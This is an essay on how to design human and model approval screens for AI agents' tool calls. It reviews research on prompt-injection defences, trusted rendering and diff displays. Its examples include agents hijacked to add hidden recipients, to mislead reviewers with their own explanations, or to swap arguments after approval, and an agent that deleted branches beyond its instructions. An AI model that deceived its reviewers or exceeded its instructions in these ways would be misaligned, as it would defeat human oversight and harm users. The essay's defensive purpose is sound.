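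Most of these systems use provenance to block calls, which can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. With the three strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack, but the agents completed 38.1 to 46.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.4 to 59.8% without a defence. On an approval card, a false alarm adds a few seconds of reading rather than causing a task to fail. Provenance that is too unreliable for blocking may therefore still be good enough for deciding which fields to emphasise.

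Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental release of FIDES in May. Developers can choose to have FIDES turn a policy violation into a request for approval, which names the tool and the label that caused the problem but not the field. The check uses the combined label of everything the agent has read so far, so after one untrusted email, the same warning can appear for every later call to a protected tool. A reviewer would learn that the agent has read something untrusted, which is true for nearly every invoice, and would still have fourteen fields to search. Microsoft acknowledges that these approvals are coarse and warns that a data source counts as trusted if the developer forgets to label it.

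### What the user asked for and what the company usually does

A trusted source can supply the wrong value. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Because the directory is trustworthy, a provenance check allows the email. In a test of 50 such substitutions, a provenance check alone allowed all 50.

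Their system, IntentFlow, has a language model turn the user's request into a list of what the user authorised, such as the action, recipients and file paths. It then compares each authority-bearing field with the list, and it stopped all 50. In a broader test of 200 attacks, 12% succeeded, compared with 50.5% under provenance alone. All 24 successful attacks changed the content of a message, event or file instead of its destination. The researchers supplied correct lists, correct labels for malicious documents and declared roles, so these figures show how well comparison can work when its inputs are correct.

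Real requests rarely contain the literal values, because people refer to colleagues and systems by other names. A stricter check that required each value to appear word for word in the request also stopped the 50 substitutions, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks for this reason. IntentFlow avoids this problem with a hand-made directory that translates "my manager" into an address.

For payments, the application can instead compare the account with the supplier record, since "Pay Harlow Print's invoice" doesn't include an account number. Looking up the account used last month reveals the mismatch. In an ordinary month the accounts match, and the application doesn't need to alert the reviewer. This check also catches an account that the company has paid before but that belongs to a different supplier, which a first-time rule would miss.

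A mismatch doesn't prove an error, because the record may be out of date. If a fraudster has already persuaded someone to update the record, the wrong number will match. Ameur and colleagues also tested 30 legitimate requests whose destinations were hard to resolve. IntentFlow completed 14 when it blocked the doubtful ones, and 28 when it asked the user instead. The second result assumes that the user always answers correctly, which is optimistic given Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

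*ArguShield* (2026) applies a similar comparison to private information. It releases each value in a call, holds it back until the user confirms, or removes it. Per-value decisions suit an approval card better than a verdict on the whole call because they identify the field to emphasise. For Harlow Print, an unfamiliar address in the notification list would be a natural value to hold back for confirmation.

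### Running the action first

Sometimes an action's fields don't contain enough information to judge it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a common command for rebuilding software. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because the project's build file defines "clean" differently. The command is a single field with the same value in both cases, so emphasising it doesn't help a reviewer tell whether it is safe.

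Their system, Caper, runs the command before an AI approver decides whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the network, runs the command and records what happens. It then reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords or keys the command read. The approver compares this report with the user's task. Caper keeps the result if the approver allows the command and restores the snapshot otherwise.

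In one case, a script that was supposed to check a project's software dependencies also opened a credentials file and tried to contact outside servers. The full record was 165 kilobytes, while the report was 3.4 kilobytes, and a person could read the report too. In tests where a tool hid harmful behavior, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks with safe tools.

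Asking a language model to *predict* the effects takes less work to set up but is much less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that observed effects reduced both harm and the blocking of safe commands, while predicted effects reduced only harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as predictors and found that models with good overall accuracy often missed many dangers. For example, if one action in 100 is risky, a model that never predicts any risk is right 99% of the time but misses every risky action. The predictions were also worse for later steps than for the next one.

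A dry run can't test the Harlow Print payment in this way. With the network off, the record would show only a failed connection to the payment service, and with the network on, the payment would go through. The service itself would have to offer a preview, which Yao and colleagues suggest for destructive tools in general. A payment preview might show the fees, the remaining balance and whether the company has already paid invoice HP-2291. All of these may belong on the card, although none is a field of the call. The preview would still look normal if the account were wrong, because it shows what the payment would do and not whether anyone wanted it.

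### Asking a language model to choose

Language models can handle unannotated tools and weigh how a field relates to the task, but much depends on their instructions. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which concerns attackers who tamper with tool descriptions, includes a prompt for checking whether a call's values are suspicious. It tells the model to accept any account, amount or recipient that appears in earlier tool results, and to answer "not suspicious" by default. That makes sense when the threat is in the tool descriptions and the data is reliable. In the Harlow Print case, the agent got the wrong account number from a document it had opened with a tool, so the prompt would tell the model to accept it.

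Another danger is that a model will omit a field that matters. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) prompts a model to list the security-critical fields of each step and the sources that may supply them. The prompt stresses completeness because the checker silently skips any field without an entry, which an attacker can exploit. On a card, an omitted field would look the same as one the model had classified as harmless.

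It is probably safer to use the model before the agent starts work. The model can draft the types for a new tool's fields, a developer can correct them, and ordinary code can apply them afterward. If the application also runs a model on each call, that model should be able to add emphasis but not reduce it for a field that a declared type has marked as consequential.

### Ranking fields by the loss that a check avoids

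These methods can easily flag six or seven fields on one card, so the application also needs an order. Let p be the chance that a field's value is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong and nobody notices, d the chance that a check reveals the error, and t the seconds the check takes. Then:

```text
expected loss without a check   p × L
expected loss with a check      p × L × (1 - d)
expected loss avoided           p × L × d
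avoided per second              p × L × d / t
```

A reviewer with limited time should start with the field that has the highest value in the last line. The following numbers for the Harlow Print payment are invented:

| Field | p | L | d | t | Loss avoided per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee account | 0.002 | $18,400 | 0.8 | 4 s | $7.36 |
| Amount | 0.005 | $3,000 | 0.9 | 3 s | $4.50 |
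| Memo | 0.05 | $5 | 0.9 | 5 s | $0.045 |
| Timeout | 0.01 | $1 | 0.5 | 3 s | $0.002 |

The loss from a wrong amount is less than the whole payment because the money still goes to a known supplier, who will probably return the excess. The account ranks first even though it is the field least likely to be wrong, while the memo, which is the most likely to be wrong, ranks near the bottom.

Suppose the reviewer spends seven seconds on the card. That is enough to check the account and the amount, which avoids an expected loss of $42.94. A display that ranked fields by the chance of error would start with the memo and the timeout. Checking those takes eight seconds and avoids an expected loss of 23 cents. This is a reason for caution about any tool that emphasises fields a model is unsure of, or that learns from past edits which fields people tend to correct, because errors in those fields may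 do little harm.

The formula also suggests a cut-off for which fields to show by default. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a second costs about 1.7 cents. At that rate, the memo is just worth checking but the timeout isn't, so the timeout can go behind "Show more fields". The real cut-off should be somewhat higher, because each check also uses up attention.

Evidence about a particular payment changes p. Say that 90% of wrong accounts are new to the company, and that 2% of correct ones are, because suppliers occasionally change banks (these numbers are invented too). If the software finds that the account is new, Bayes' rule gives:

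```text
P(wrong | new) = (0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.02) ≈ 0.083
```

The warning raises the chance of an error from one in 500 to about one in twelve, and the value of checking the account to roughly $300 per second. It also makes slower checks worthwhile. A five-minute telephone call that detects 99% of wrong accounts avoids about 12 cents of expected loss per second before the warning and about $5 after it, slightly more than reading the amount does.

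Both d and t depend largely on the display. The table assumes that a check finds 80% of wrong account numbers, which is plausible only if the card shows the old number beside the new one. If the card shows only the new number and d falls to 0.05, checking the account avoids only 46 cents of loss per second, and the account ranks below the amount. The application should then add the old number rather than give the account less space, because the score is low only because that information is missing.

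Ranking fields one at a time fails when they matter only in combination. Amount and currency, for example, should form one item with a single p, L, d and t, and so should a file path and a setting that extends a deletion to every subfolder. ASU allows at most one amount and one currency in a call, so their pairing is always clear. It also never adds amounts, because an agent could include 10,000 in one field and minus 10,000 in another to make the total look harmless. Some combinations extend beyond a single call. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, point out that highlighting the destination isn't enough when a violation depends on earlier steps.

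### Who should set the losses?

Rough loss estimates are still useful. If the estimate for the account were 100 times too high, correcting it would still leave the account ranked above the memo. A much smaller error could swap the account and the amount, but both would stay at the top of the card.

Somebody still has to choose which fields matter. The tool's developer knows what each field does but not how much an error would harm a particular customer, and a dishonest developer could understate the harm. The company knows its own payments. Users have preferences that neither the developer nor the company can guess. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and too lax for one who never wants to share passport details.

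A sensible division would have the developer declare each field's type, the company set a loss for each type, and users raise the losses for their own work. Lowering a loss should require more authority than raising it, and the agent should not be able to set or change types or losses. Stating losses in dollars may also reduce, but won't eliminate, the disagreement that appears when people rate actions only as "safe" or "risky". For harms without a price, such as leaking a customer's records, the company could use a few broad levels and put any harm it can't undo in the highest one.

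Tools without declared types remain a problem, and they are common according to the registry figures. ASU always sends their calls to a reviewer and marks them on the card, while IntentFlow's stricter version blocks unknown tools. The cautious choice for the display is to treat each undeclared field as consequential until somebody classifies it. The first card for a new payment tool would then show all fourteen fields, including the timeout, which would give the developer a good reason to classify them soon.

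## Who should write the text that the reviewer reads?

A developer can classify all fourteen fields of the Harlow Print payment correctly and then lose the benefit by letting the agent describe the payment. The agent is the easiest source of text for the approval card because it has just composed the call and writes fluent English. But the reviewer is there to check the agent. If the agent is mistaken about the payment, its description will probably contain the same mistake, and if an attacker controls the agent, the attacker also controls the description. The developer can instead use trusted rendering, which builds the card from the call that will run, with code the agent cannot influence. Designers of digital signatures have long followed a similar principle, "what you see is what you sign".

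### One email, two cards

Kodathala and colleagues, who built the ASU gateway, illustrate the choice with the blind-copy trick mentioned earlier, in which an agent under an attacker's control emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in an outside address. The agent's description is accurate except that it leaves out the copy. In simplified form, the reviewer could see either of these cards:

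```text
WRITTEN BY THE AGENT

Sending report.txt to boss@example.test
with the subject 'Weekly report'.

[ Approve ]   [ Deny ]
```

```text
BUILT FROM THE CALL

SEND to "boss@example.test", "collector@example.test"
Warning: 2 recipients

to         "boss@example.test"
bcc        "collector@example.test"
subject    "Weekly report"

> Agent's explanation (untrusted)

[ Approve ]   [ Deny ]
```

Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the first and refused the second. A careful person couldn't do better with the first card, because an honest agent sending an honest email would produce the same text. Sending the card to the reviewer's phone wouldn't help if the agent still wrote it.

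Misleading text can also come from the web page an agent is using. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a browser agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to a stranger. If the card shown to the reviewer copied the button's label, the reviewer would see only a request to save a draft. The researchers' software instead reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit, and displays them in the browser's own window frame, where the page cannot alter them.

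### From the call to the card

ASU runs on a separate machine between the agent and the services it uses. It first normalises the call so that the same action always has the same form. For example, it expands file paths to their full location and puts email addresses in lower case. Without this step, a path could appear to lead into the project folder but lead somewhere else.

ASU then builds an effect descriptor, which records the tool, the kind of effect, every argument with its type, and all the targets. The agent's explanation is not part of it. From the descriptor, ASU computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes, and renders the card. The card goes straight to the reviewer's phone, while the agent receives only a reference number. If the reviewer approves, the phone signs the digest and ASU runs the stored descriptor:

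```text
descriptor = normalise(tool call)
digest     = SHA-256(descriptor)
card       = render(descriptor)
approval   = phone's signature over (digest, reference number, one-time value)
execution  = run(stored descriptor), once only
```

The approval therefore covers every argument, whereas European payment rules only require it to cover the amount and the payee. If the agent later submits different arguments under the same reference number, ASU rejects them. However, the phone does not display what it signs, so the reviewer still depends on ASU's web page to show the right card.

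An accurate card is of little use if a different action can run after the reviewer clicks. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in eight approval mechanisms from existing agent frameworks, and in four of them the arguments could be changed after approval. Vercel's optional signature, described earlier, guards against this. Irshad and colleagues' browser rereads the recipient and amount as the request leaves, and stops if either differs from what the reviewer approved.

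### Six rules for the card

An attacker who can't write the card can still choose many of the values printed on it. ASU therefore follows six rules when it renders them:

1. It puts text values in quotation marks and shows their types. Otherwise two different calls could produce the same card, for example if one contained the yes/no value true and the other the word "true".
2. It makes unusual characters visible, replaces long runs of blanks with a count, and shortens long values, with a warning and a button to expand them. Otherwise invisible characters could push the harmful part of a value off the screen.
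3. It confines field names that the agent chose to a separate section and gives each a fixed prefix. Otherwise an agent could name a field "Verified by client", and the reviewer might take this for the gateway's own label.
4. It lists all the targets in the title and applies the first-time check to each, as described earlier. This exposes the blind copy.
5. It flags any command that hands code to an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. The program's name looks equally harmless whatever the code does.
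6. It folds the agent's explanation away and labels it untrusted, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake it for a fact about the call.

Some of these failures occur in existing software. The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user a question through a form. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the protocol's Python kit, it passed on the server's text unchanged, including hidden characters and imitation labels. A payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical questions, and both went through after the user accepted. The protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode. Of the ten agent frameworks and products the researchers audited, only OpenClaw, an open-source agent, came with a card that reveals invisible characters and limits the length of values. The others mostly leave the card to the developer.

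The rules ensure that the card matches the call, but not that the values in the call are right. The payee's name in the Harlow Print payment is text the agent supplied. A payment to a thief's account could carry the same name, and a trusted card would print both accurately. The sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a related weakness. It shows a name the merchant chose, while the payment depends on an identifier, so two payees can look the same.

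A trusted card can also be cluttered. ASU's full card includes the user, agent and session identifiers and the digest, which are boilerplate to someone deciding whether to send an email. A developer can collapse these fields without weakening the guarantee, as long as trusted code decides what to collapse.

### How much difference does a trusted card make?

No human reviewers took part in the ASU experiments. The approvers were either language models or simulated reviewers, which are programs that follow fixed rules.

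Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each time, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked. A simulated reviewer compared the card with the user's task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time with the trusted card. The successful attacks in the second case all used actions, such as fetching a web page, that ASU's policy allowed without review.

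This simulated reviewer knows exactly what the right card should look like, so its result is an upper limit on what a person could achieve. The researchers also simulated a more fallible reviewer, which misses each kind of difference at an assumed rate, such as 20% for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign. In a separate scripted test of false descriptions, the attacks succeeded against this reviewer every time with the agent's card and 10% of the time with the trusted one. The tests show that the trusted card contains the information needed to catch the attacks, but not how often people would use it.

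The experiment with language models measured real decisions, though not human ones. Results for models matter in their own right because Anthropic has made a model the default approver in Claude Code for many users. Fifteen models from nine companies judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Each model also saw the user's original request. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when given the agent's description alone and 98% when given the trusted card. Every model did better with the card, and even the weakest refused 90% of the harmful requests.

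Part of this gap comes from the test's design. In nine of the 23 harmful requests, the agent substituted a target, hid text or added a recipient, and its description gave no sign of this. The models caught none of the nine from the description and all of them from the card. When a web address contained a look-alike letter, the agent's description repeated the address, and the models caught 96% of these cases without the card. The card's advantage should therefore be smaller with an agent that describes its actions fully and honestly. But a reviewer who sees only the description can't tell whether it is complete and honest.

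The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw only the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the researchers put placeholder text where an email's body or an attached report would be. The card displayed the placeholder, and the models objected that the agent was not sending the requested report. They gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if harmful requests counted as missed whenever the refusal mentioned a placeholder. Real calls also contain odd-looking values, such as file references in place of file contents. A card that shows more of them gives the approver more to object to, so the developer has to display them in a form that people recognise.

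Leaving fields off the card also lets more attacks through, especially when the reviewer is fallible. The fallible reviewer, as mentioned earlier, let through 20% of attacks with the payee-and-amount card and 6% with the full card. For the reviewer that never overlooks a visible difference, the figures were 5% and 3%. This is probably because many attacks change several fields at once. A perfect reviewer needs to see only one of the changes, but a fallible reviewer benefits from having several chances to notice that something is wrong. This is an argument against shortening a card to the one or two most important fields, even if the software has picked them correctly.

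The signing phone made almost no difference. ASU's results matched those of a trusted card on the agent's own machine in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only ASU offered to allow similar actions in future. None of the experiments let the attacker control that machine's display, the main situation where a separate phone should help. A company that trusts its own machines could therefore get most of the benefit without the phone.

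Irshad and colleagues report an equally large improvement for browser agents. They tested five models on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any approval step, 72% with a confirmation based on the page's labels, and 0% with a card built from the real action. But their simulated reviewer refused every request the card marked as high-risk, so the 0% rate shows that the software marked or blocked every attack the agents attempted. A person who ignored the warnings would do worse.

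The closest evidence about people comes from Hossain and colleagues, who were mainly studying statements that combine an action with the steps before it. Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description and 43.3% when they saw the exact arguments. Only 20 people saw each version, so the difference could be due to chance. It is also far smaller than the gains in the simulations.

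### The case for the agent's own explanation

A tool call doesn't include the agent's reason for making it. A reviewer who sees a request to delete a folder may reasonably want to know why, and the agent is the obvious one to ask. An honest agent's explanation can also expose its mistake. If the card for the Harlow Print payment included the sentence "I used the new bank details on the invoice", an alert bookkeeper would phone to check those details.

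But a dishonest agent can use the same space. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who believes the agent's text whenever the card shows any. Against this reviewer, 54% of the attacks succeeded with the trusted card, the same share as with the card written by the agent. When the researchers removed the explanation, the figure fell to 5%. Even the short card with only the payee and amount let through fewer attacks (18%) than the full card with an explanation, because it had no room for the agent's text.

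The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols, to prove that ASU runs only actions that the reviewer has approved. The proof assumes that the reviewer bases the decision on the trusted part of the card. When they dropped this assumption, Tamarin found the expected attack, in which the explanation describes a small payment to a friend but the call sends a larger one to the attacker.

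The language models mostly did not believe the explanation, and removing it from the trusted card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Whether real approvers believe it is still an open question. Anthropic got a less reassuring result while developing auto mode's classifier, which was worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision.

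The two results may differ because the cases differed. In the ASU tests, the harmful call usually conflicted visibly with the user's request, for example by adding a recipient. Anthropic's cases depended more on how the request was interpreted. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. It is debatable whether the request covered that, so a persuasive explanation has more influence.

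Research on phone permissions suggests that people are more likely to approve a request when the requester explains it. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) had 473 people use mock-ups of phone apps that asked for access to things such as the camera or location. When the app gave a reason, people granted access more often and felt better informed. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested different wordings on 960 people. One message asked for the camera so that the app would "work correctly". Another explained that the app couldn't scan documents without it and promised not to collect personal data or send it off the phone. People were more likely to agree to the second kind of wording, and it made them feel more in control. It gives more information, but an app that broke the promise could use the same words. Neither study tested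 false explanations or AI agents, so they don't show how often a requester's text would deceive people.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people aren't suspicious enough of AI agents to catch deception. In the study, 303 people worked with agents that attackers had compromised, on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or handling email. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, although about three quarters had felt confident that they could recognise the risks of AI. The participants were using an agent to get work done, and reviewing approval cards instead might have made them more alert. Even so, it would be unwise to design a card that relies on reviewers distrusting what the agent writes.

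### Hiding, folding or labelling it

Labelling the explanation "untrusted" and leaving it in view is the weakest protection. It works only if reviewers remember the label while reading a fluent paragraph, and they will soon stop noticing a label that appears on every card. The label could even increase their trust in the agent. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often had this effect, apparently because they made the agent seem more transparent. The helpful warnings interrupted people's work and made checking easy, and a permanent label does neither.

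Hiding the explanation completely gives the most protection, and there is little reason to show any of it to a model approver. The ASU models caught 97% of harmful requests without the explanation and 98% with it. However, an approver needs to know what the user wanted. When Anthropic gave its classifier only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore added the user's own messages.

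An approval card can quote the user's request word for word, which shows the purpose of the action without relying on the agent. This is especially useful to a reviewer who didn't write the request. Provenance can supply much of the remaining context. If trusted code records that the account number came from an emailed PDF, the reviewer learns this even if the agent would have left it out. If reviewers want a plain sentence, the developer can write a template that includes the account and have code fill in the values from the call.

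Folding the agent's explanation of its reasoning, such as why it chose one of two possible invoices, seems the best compromise. A reviewer with a question can open the explanation, and everyone else can decide without it. Kodathala and colleagues compared cards with and without the explanation, but did not measure whether or when people open a folded one. Some hurried reviewers may open it first because a paragraph is easier to read than a list of fields. For payments above a limit, the application could keep the explanation closed until the reviewer has confirmed the account and the amount.

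For Harlow Print, the result might look like this:

```text
You asked:   "Pay Harlow Print's invoice HP-2291"

Pay USD 18,400.00 to account 8830172958
Name given for this account: "Harlow Print"
Account number taken from: HP-2291.pdf (email attachment)

Notify: "billing@harlowprint.example"

> Show all 14 fields
> Agent's explanation (not checked)

[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
```

The agent writes none of the sentences the reviewer sees, and it can't remove the line about the PDF. The card still needs to show last month's account number beside the new one.

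## What have code review and diff tools learned about showing a change?

Printing last month's account number beside the new one would turn part of the approval card into a diff, a display of the differences between two versions of something. Programmers use diffs in code review, where one developer reads another's changes before they become part of a program. The review tool shows what changed instead of the whole program. Most of what reviewers see is harmless, but it may contain one wrong value, as in the Harlow Print payment. Gullstrand Heander (2025) notes in *Towards Modeling and Improving Human-Centered Code Review* that a review tool from 1990 already compared old and new code this way, and that today's most popular tools still do. Researchers have therefore had time to study where reviewers look and what they miss.

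### One change in several forms

Suppose the company keeps its suppliers' details in a settings file, and the agent proposes an edit. It adds a heading, "suppliers", above the records and indents everything below it. It also replaces Harlow Print's old account number, 4471920356, with the one from the emailed invoice. A standard diff would look like this:

```diff
-harlow_print:
-  account: "4471920356"
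-  terms_days: 30
-  contact: billing@harlowprint.example
+suppliers:
+  harlow_print:
+    account: "8830172958"
+    terms_days: 30
+    contact: billing@harlowprint.example
```

The tool treats each version as a sequence of lines and finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that occurs in both versions in the same order. Let L(i, j) be its length for the first i lines of the old file and the first j lines of the new one:

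```text
L(i, 0) = L(0, j) = 0
L(i, j) = L(i-1, j-1) + 1                if old line i = new line j
L(i, j) = max( L(i-1, j), L(i, j-1) )    otherwise

deleted lines = length of old file - L
added lines   = length of new file - L
```

*BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to an algorithm from 1976. Git, which most programmers use to track versions, normally uses a faster method by Myers that finds the fewest deletions and additions. Neither method can report that a line was edited or moved. A line with two extra spaces counts as a different line, so in this example L is 0, and the tool reports four deletions and five additions. With 50 suppliers in the file, it would report 200 deletions and 201 additions, and the line with the new account number would look like all the others.

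Git can also ignore spaces when it compares lines. That leaves one deletion and two additions, however many suppliers the file contains. A word-level diff marks the change inside the line:

```text
{+suppliers:+}
  harlow_print:
    account: [-"4471920356"-]{+"8830172958"+}
    terms_days: 30
    contact: billing@harlowprint.example
```

This puts the old number beside the new one. Comparing individual characters would be less helpful here, because the tool would match digits that the two numbers share by chance.

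A syntax-tree diff compares structure instead of text. It parses each version into a tree, in which the account number is a branch of the Harlow Print record, and then works out which parts of the two trees correspond. GumTree, an influential tool of this kind, first searches from the top for identical branches and then works upwards from these to match the remaining parts. For the supplier file, a tree diff could reduce the edit to three actions:

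```text
insert   suppliers
move     harlow_print, into suppliers
update   harlow_print > account: "4471920356" -> "8830172958"
```

The last line is nearly what an approval card needs, since it gives the field's name and both values.

### What the shorter forms can hide

Each of these simplifications assumes that some kind of difference doesn't matter, and sometimes it does. In Python, indentation determines which lines a condition controls:

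```diff
 if approved:
     log(invoice)
-    pay(invoice)
+pay(invoice)
```

The new version pays the invoice whether or not anyone approved it. A diff that ignores spaces would be empty.

Folding has the same weakness. GitHub, a site for hosting and reviewing code, collapses files it recognises as machine-generated, so the reviewer has to click to see the changes. A lock file, which is a generated list of the exact packages a program will download, can run to thousands of lines, so collapsing it usually helps. But an attacker who changes one download address in it can replace a package with a malicious one.

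Moved code causes trouble because a line diff shows it as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. Lu and colleagues give an example from a real project in which a developer moved a three-line block under a condition and copied it under a second condition. Git displayed this as 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones. Their tool, BDiff, recognises such moves and copies. By default, it ignores single-line moves because short lines often match by accident.

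Tree diffs can also match the wrong pieces of code. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) describes a change in which a developer replaced two copies of the same code with one shared function. GumTree allows each piece of old code to match only one piece of new code, so it matched the first copy correctly but the second to unrelated code. The paper cites an earlier comparison that found inaccurate matches by GumTree in 20 to 29% of file revisions. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis's tool extends RefactoringMiner, which recognises common ways of restructuring a program, and it matched code considerably more accurately on 988 real changes. This accuracy comes partly from using the rules of the programming language, so the tool needs adapting for each new language. Line diffs work on any text, which is one reason they remain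 the default.

There is little evidence on whether better diffs help reviewers catch errors. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite experiments in which tree diffs helped professional developers understand complex changes. But they note that most evaluations of tree diffs measure how many parts the tool matched or how short its list of edits was, assuming that a shorter list is easier to understand. They show real cases in which the shorter list misleads. Lu and colleagues had ten people rate the quality of BDiff's output, which is closer to what matters but doesn't measure how many bugs a reviewer would find with it.

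### Where reviewers look

The evidence about file order is better. GitHub and Gerrit, both common review tools, list changed files alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects the bugs people find. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug denied level 2 customers a 10% discount that the documentation promised to levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply the wrong shipping cost to the UK.

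| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the file from first to last lowered the odds of detecting the discount error by 64%. The difference for the missing "break" could easily be due to chance (p = 0.346). Perhaps position matters more when the reviewer has to compare two things, such as the discount rule and its documentation, than when the error is visible in the code itself. This is only a guess from two bugs, but if it is right, position may also matter when a reviewer checks an account number, which requires a comparison too.

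Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most didn't notice the effect. Afterwards, 73% said the position of the discount error had not influenced whether they found it. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when a card's layout makes them miss things.

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after allowing for their size and whether they contained tests. A reanalysis of the same data in Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) puts the drop at around 16% per file.

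The effect on finished software looks much smaller. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, followed files from 330,343 pull requests to see whether developers later changed them to fix a bug. Developers did so for 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. Alphabetical order also determines which kinds of file come last, so position may not cause even this small gap. The measure is also crude, because more than half of all files count as buggy and many of the fixes probably have nothing to do with what the reviewer missed.

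The number of files made more difference to the attention each one received. In Rahman and colleagues' model, each additional file lowers any given file's odds of getting a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held throughout, ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read a file carefully and have nothing to say. But if the same is true of fields, hiding boilerplate should help even when the account number is already at the top.

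Reviewers can spend more time looking at a passage without checking it more carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers highlighted some passages and labelled them as AI-generated. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the most complex passage, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure how closely they were reading, did not change. Several participants believed they had been more thorough.

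The researchers planted faults but didn't score whether people found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) cites a study in which background styling changed where novice programmers looked but didn't significantly change how well they understood the code.

In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the label included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Seven of them treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, their eyes moving back and forth between the two. This supports quoting the user's request on an approval card, close to the values that should match it.

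### Predicting the lines that need attention

If later files get less attention, a tool could try to identify risky lines anywhere in a change. REVSPOT, a machine-learning tool from 2022, predicts which lines will receive a reviewer's comment and which ones the author will revise. In tests on three open-source projects, its top-10 accuracy was 81% for comments and 93% for revisions. Top-10 accuracy counts a success when at least one of the ten highest-ranked lines is right, so 81% is not the share of commented lines that the tool found. The tests compared its predictions with past reviews and did not measure whether reviewers found more bugs when they used the tool.

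Training on past reviews has another drawback. If reviewers rarely comment on later files, a tool that learns from their comments may learn to ignore those files too. Similarly, software that learns which fields to emphasise from reviewers' past corrections could treat the notification list as safe if reviewers have never questioned it.

*ACoRA* (Ochodek and Staron, 2025) is meant to show the reviewer what might be wrong with a line, which REVSPOT doesn't do. It finds similar lines that reviewers commented on before and labels the new line with the kind of problem they raised. The labels were entirely correct for 35 to 41% of code fragments and at least partly correct for 76 to 84%. These figures also describe the tool's output, not what reviewers did with it.

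Newer tools use large language models, but finding the riskiest parts of a change is still difficult. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, which Meta built to direct reviewers to those parts in AI-written changes. One pass of the model proposes regions, a second rejects weak candidates, and the reviewer sees the top few. On 208 changes with a known problem, at least one of the top five regions matched the problem's location about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. The known problems came from human reviewers' comments, so Spotlight may also have found real problems that nobody had mentioned. Even so, a person who read only the highlighted regions would usually have missed the known problem.

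Meta also uses Spotlight to help decide which code changes authors can approve without a colleague's review. Developers later reverted 0.33% of these self-approved changes and 0.17% of ordinary ones, although Meta attributed no defects to the self-approved changes. Teams opted in to the early trial, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and developers can revert a change for reasons other than a bug. Still, the higher rate is a reason not to treat a lack of highlights as approval.

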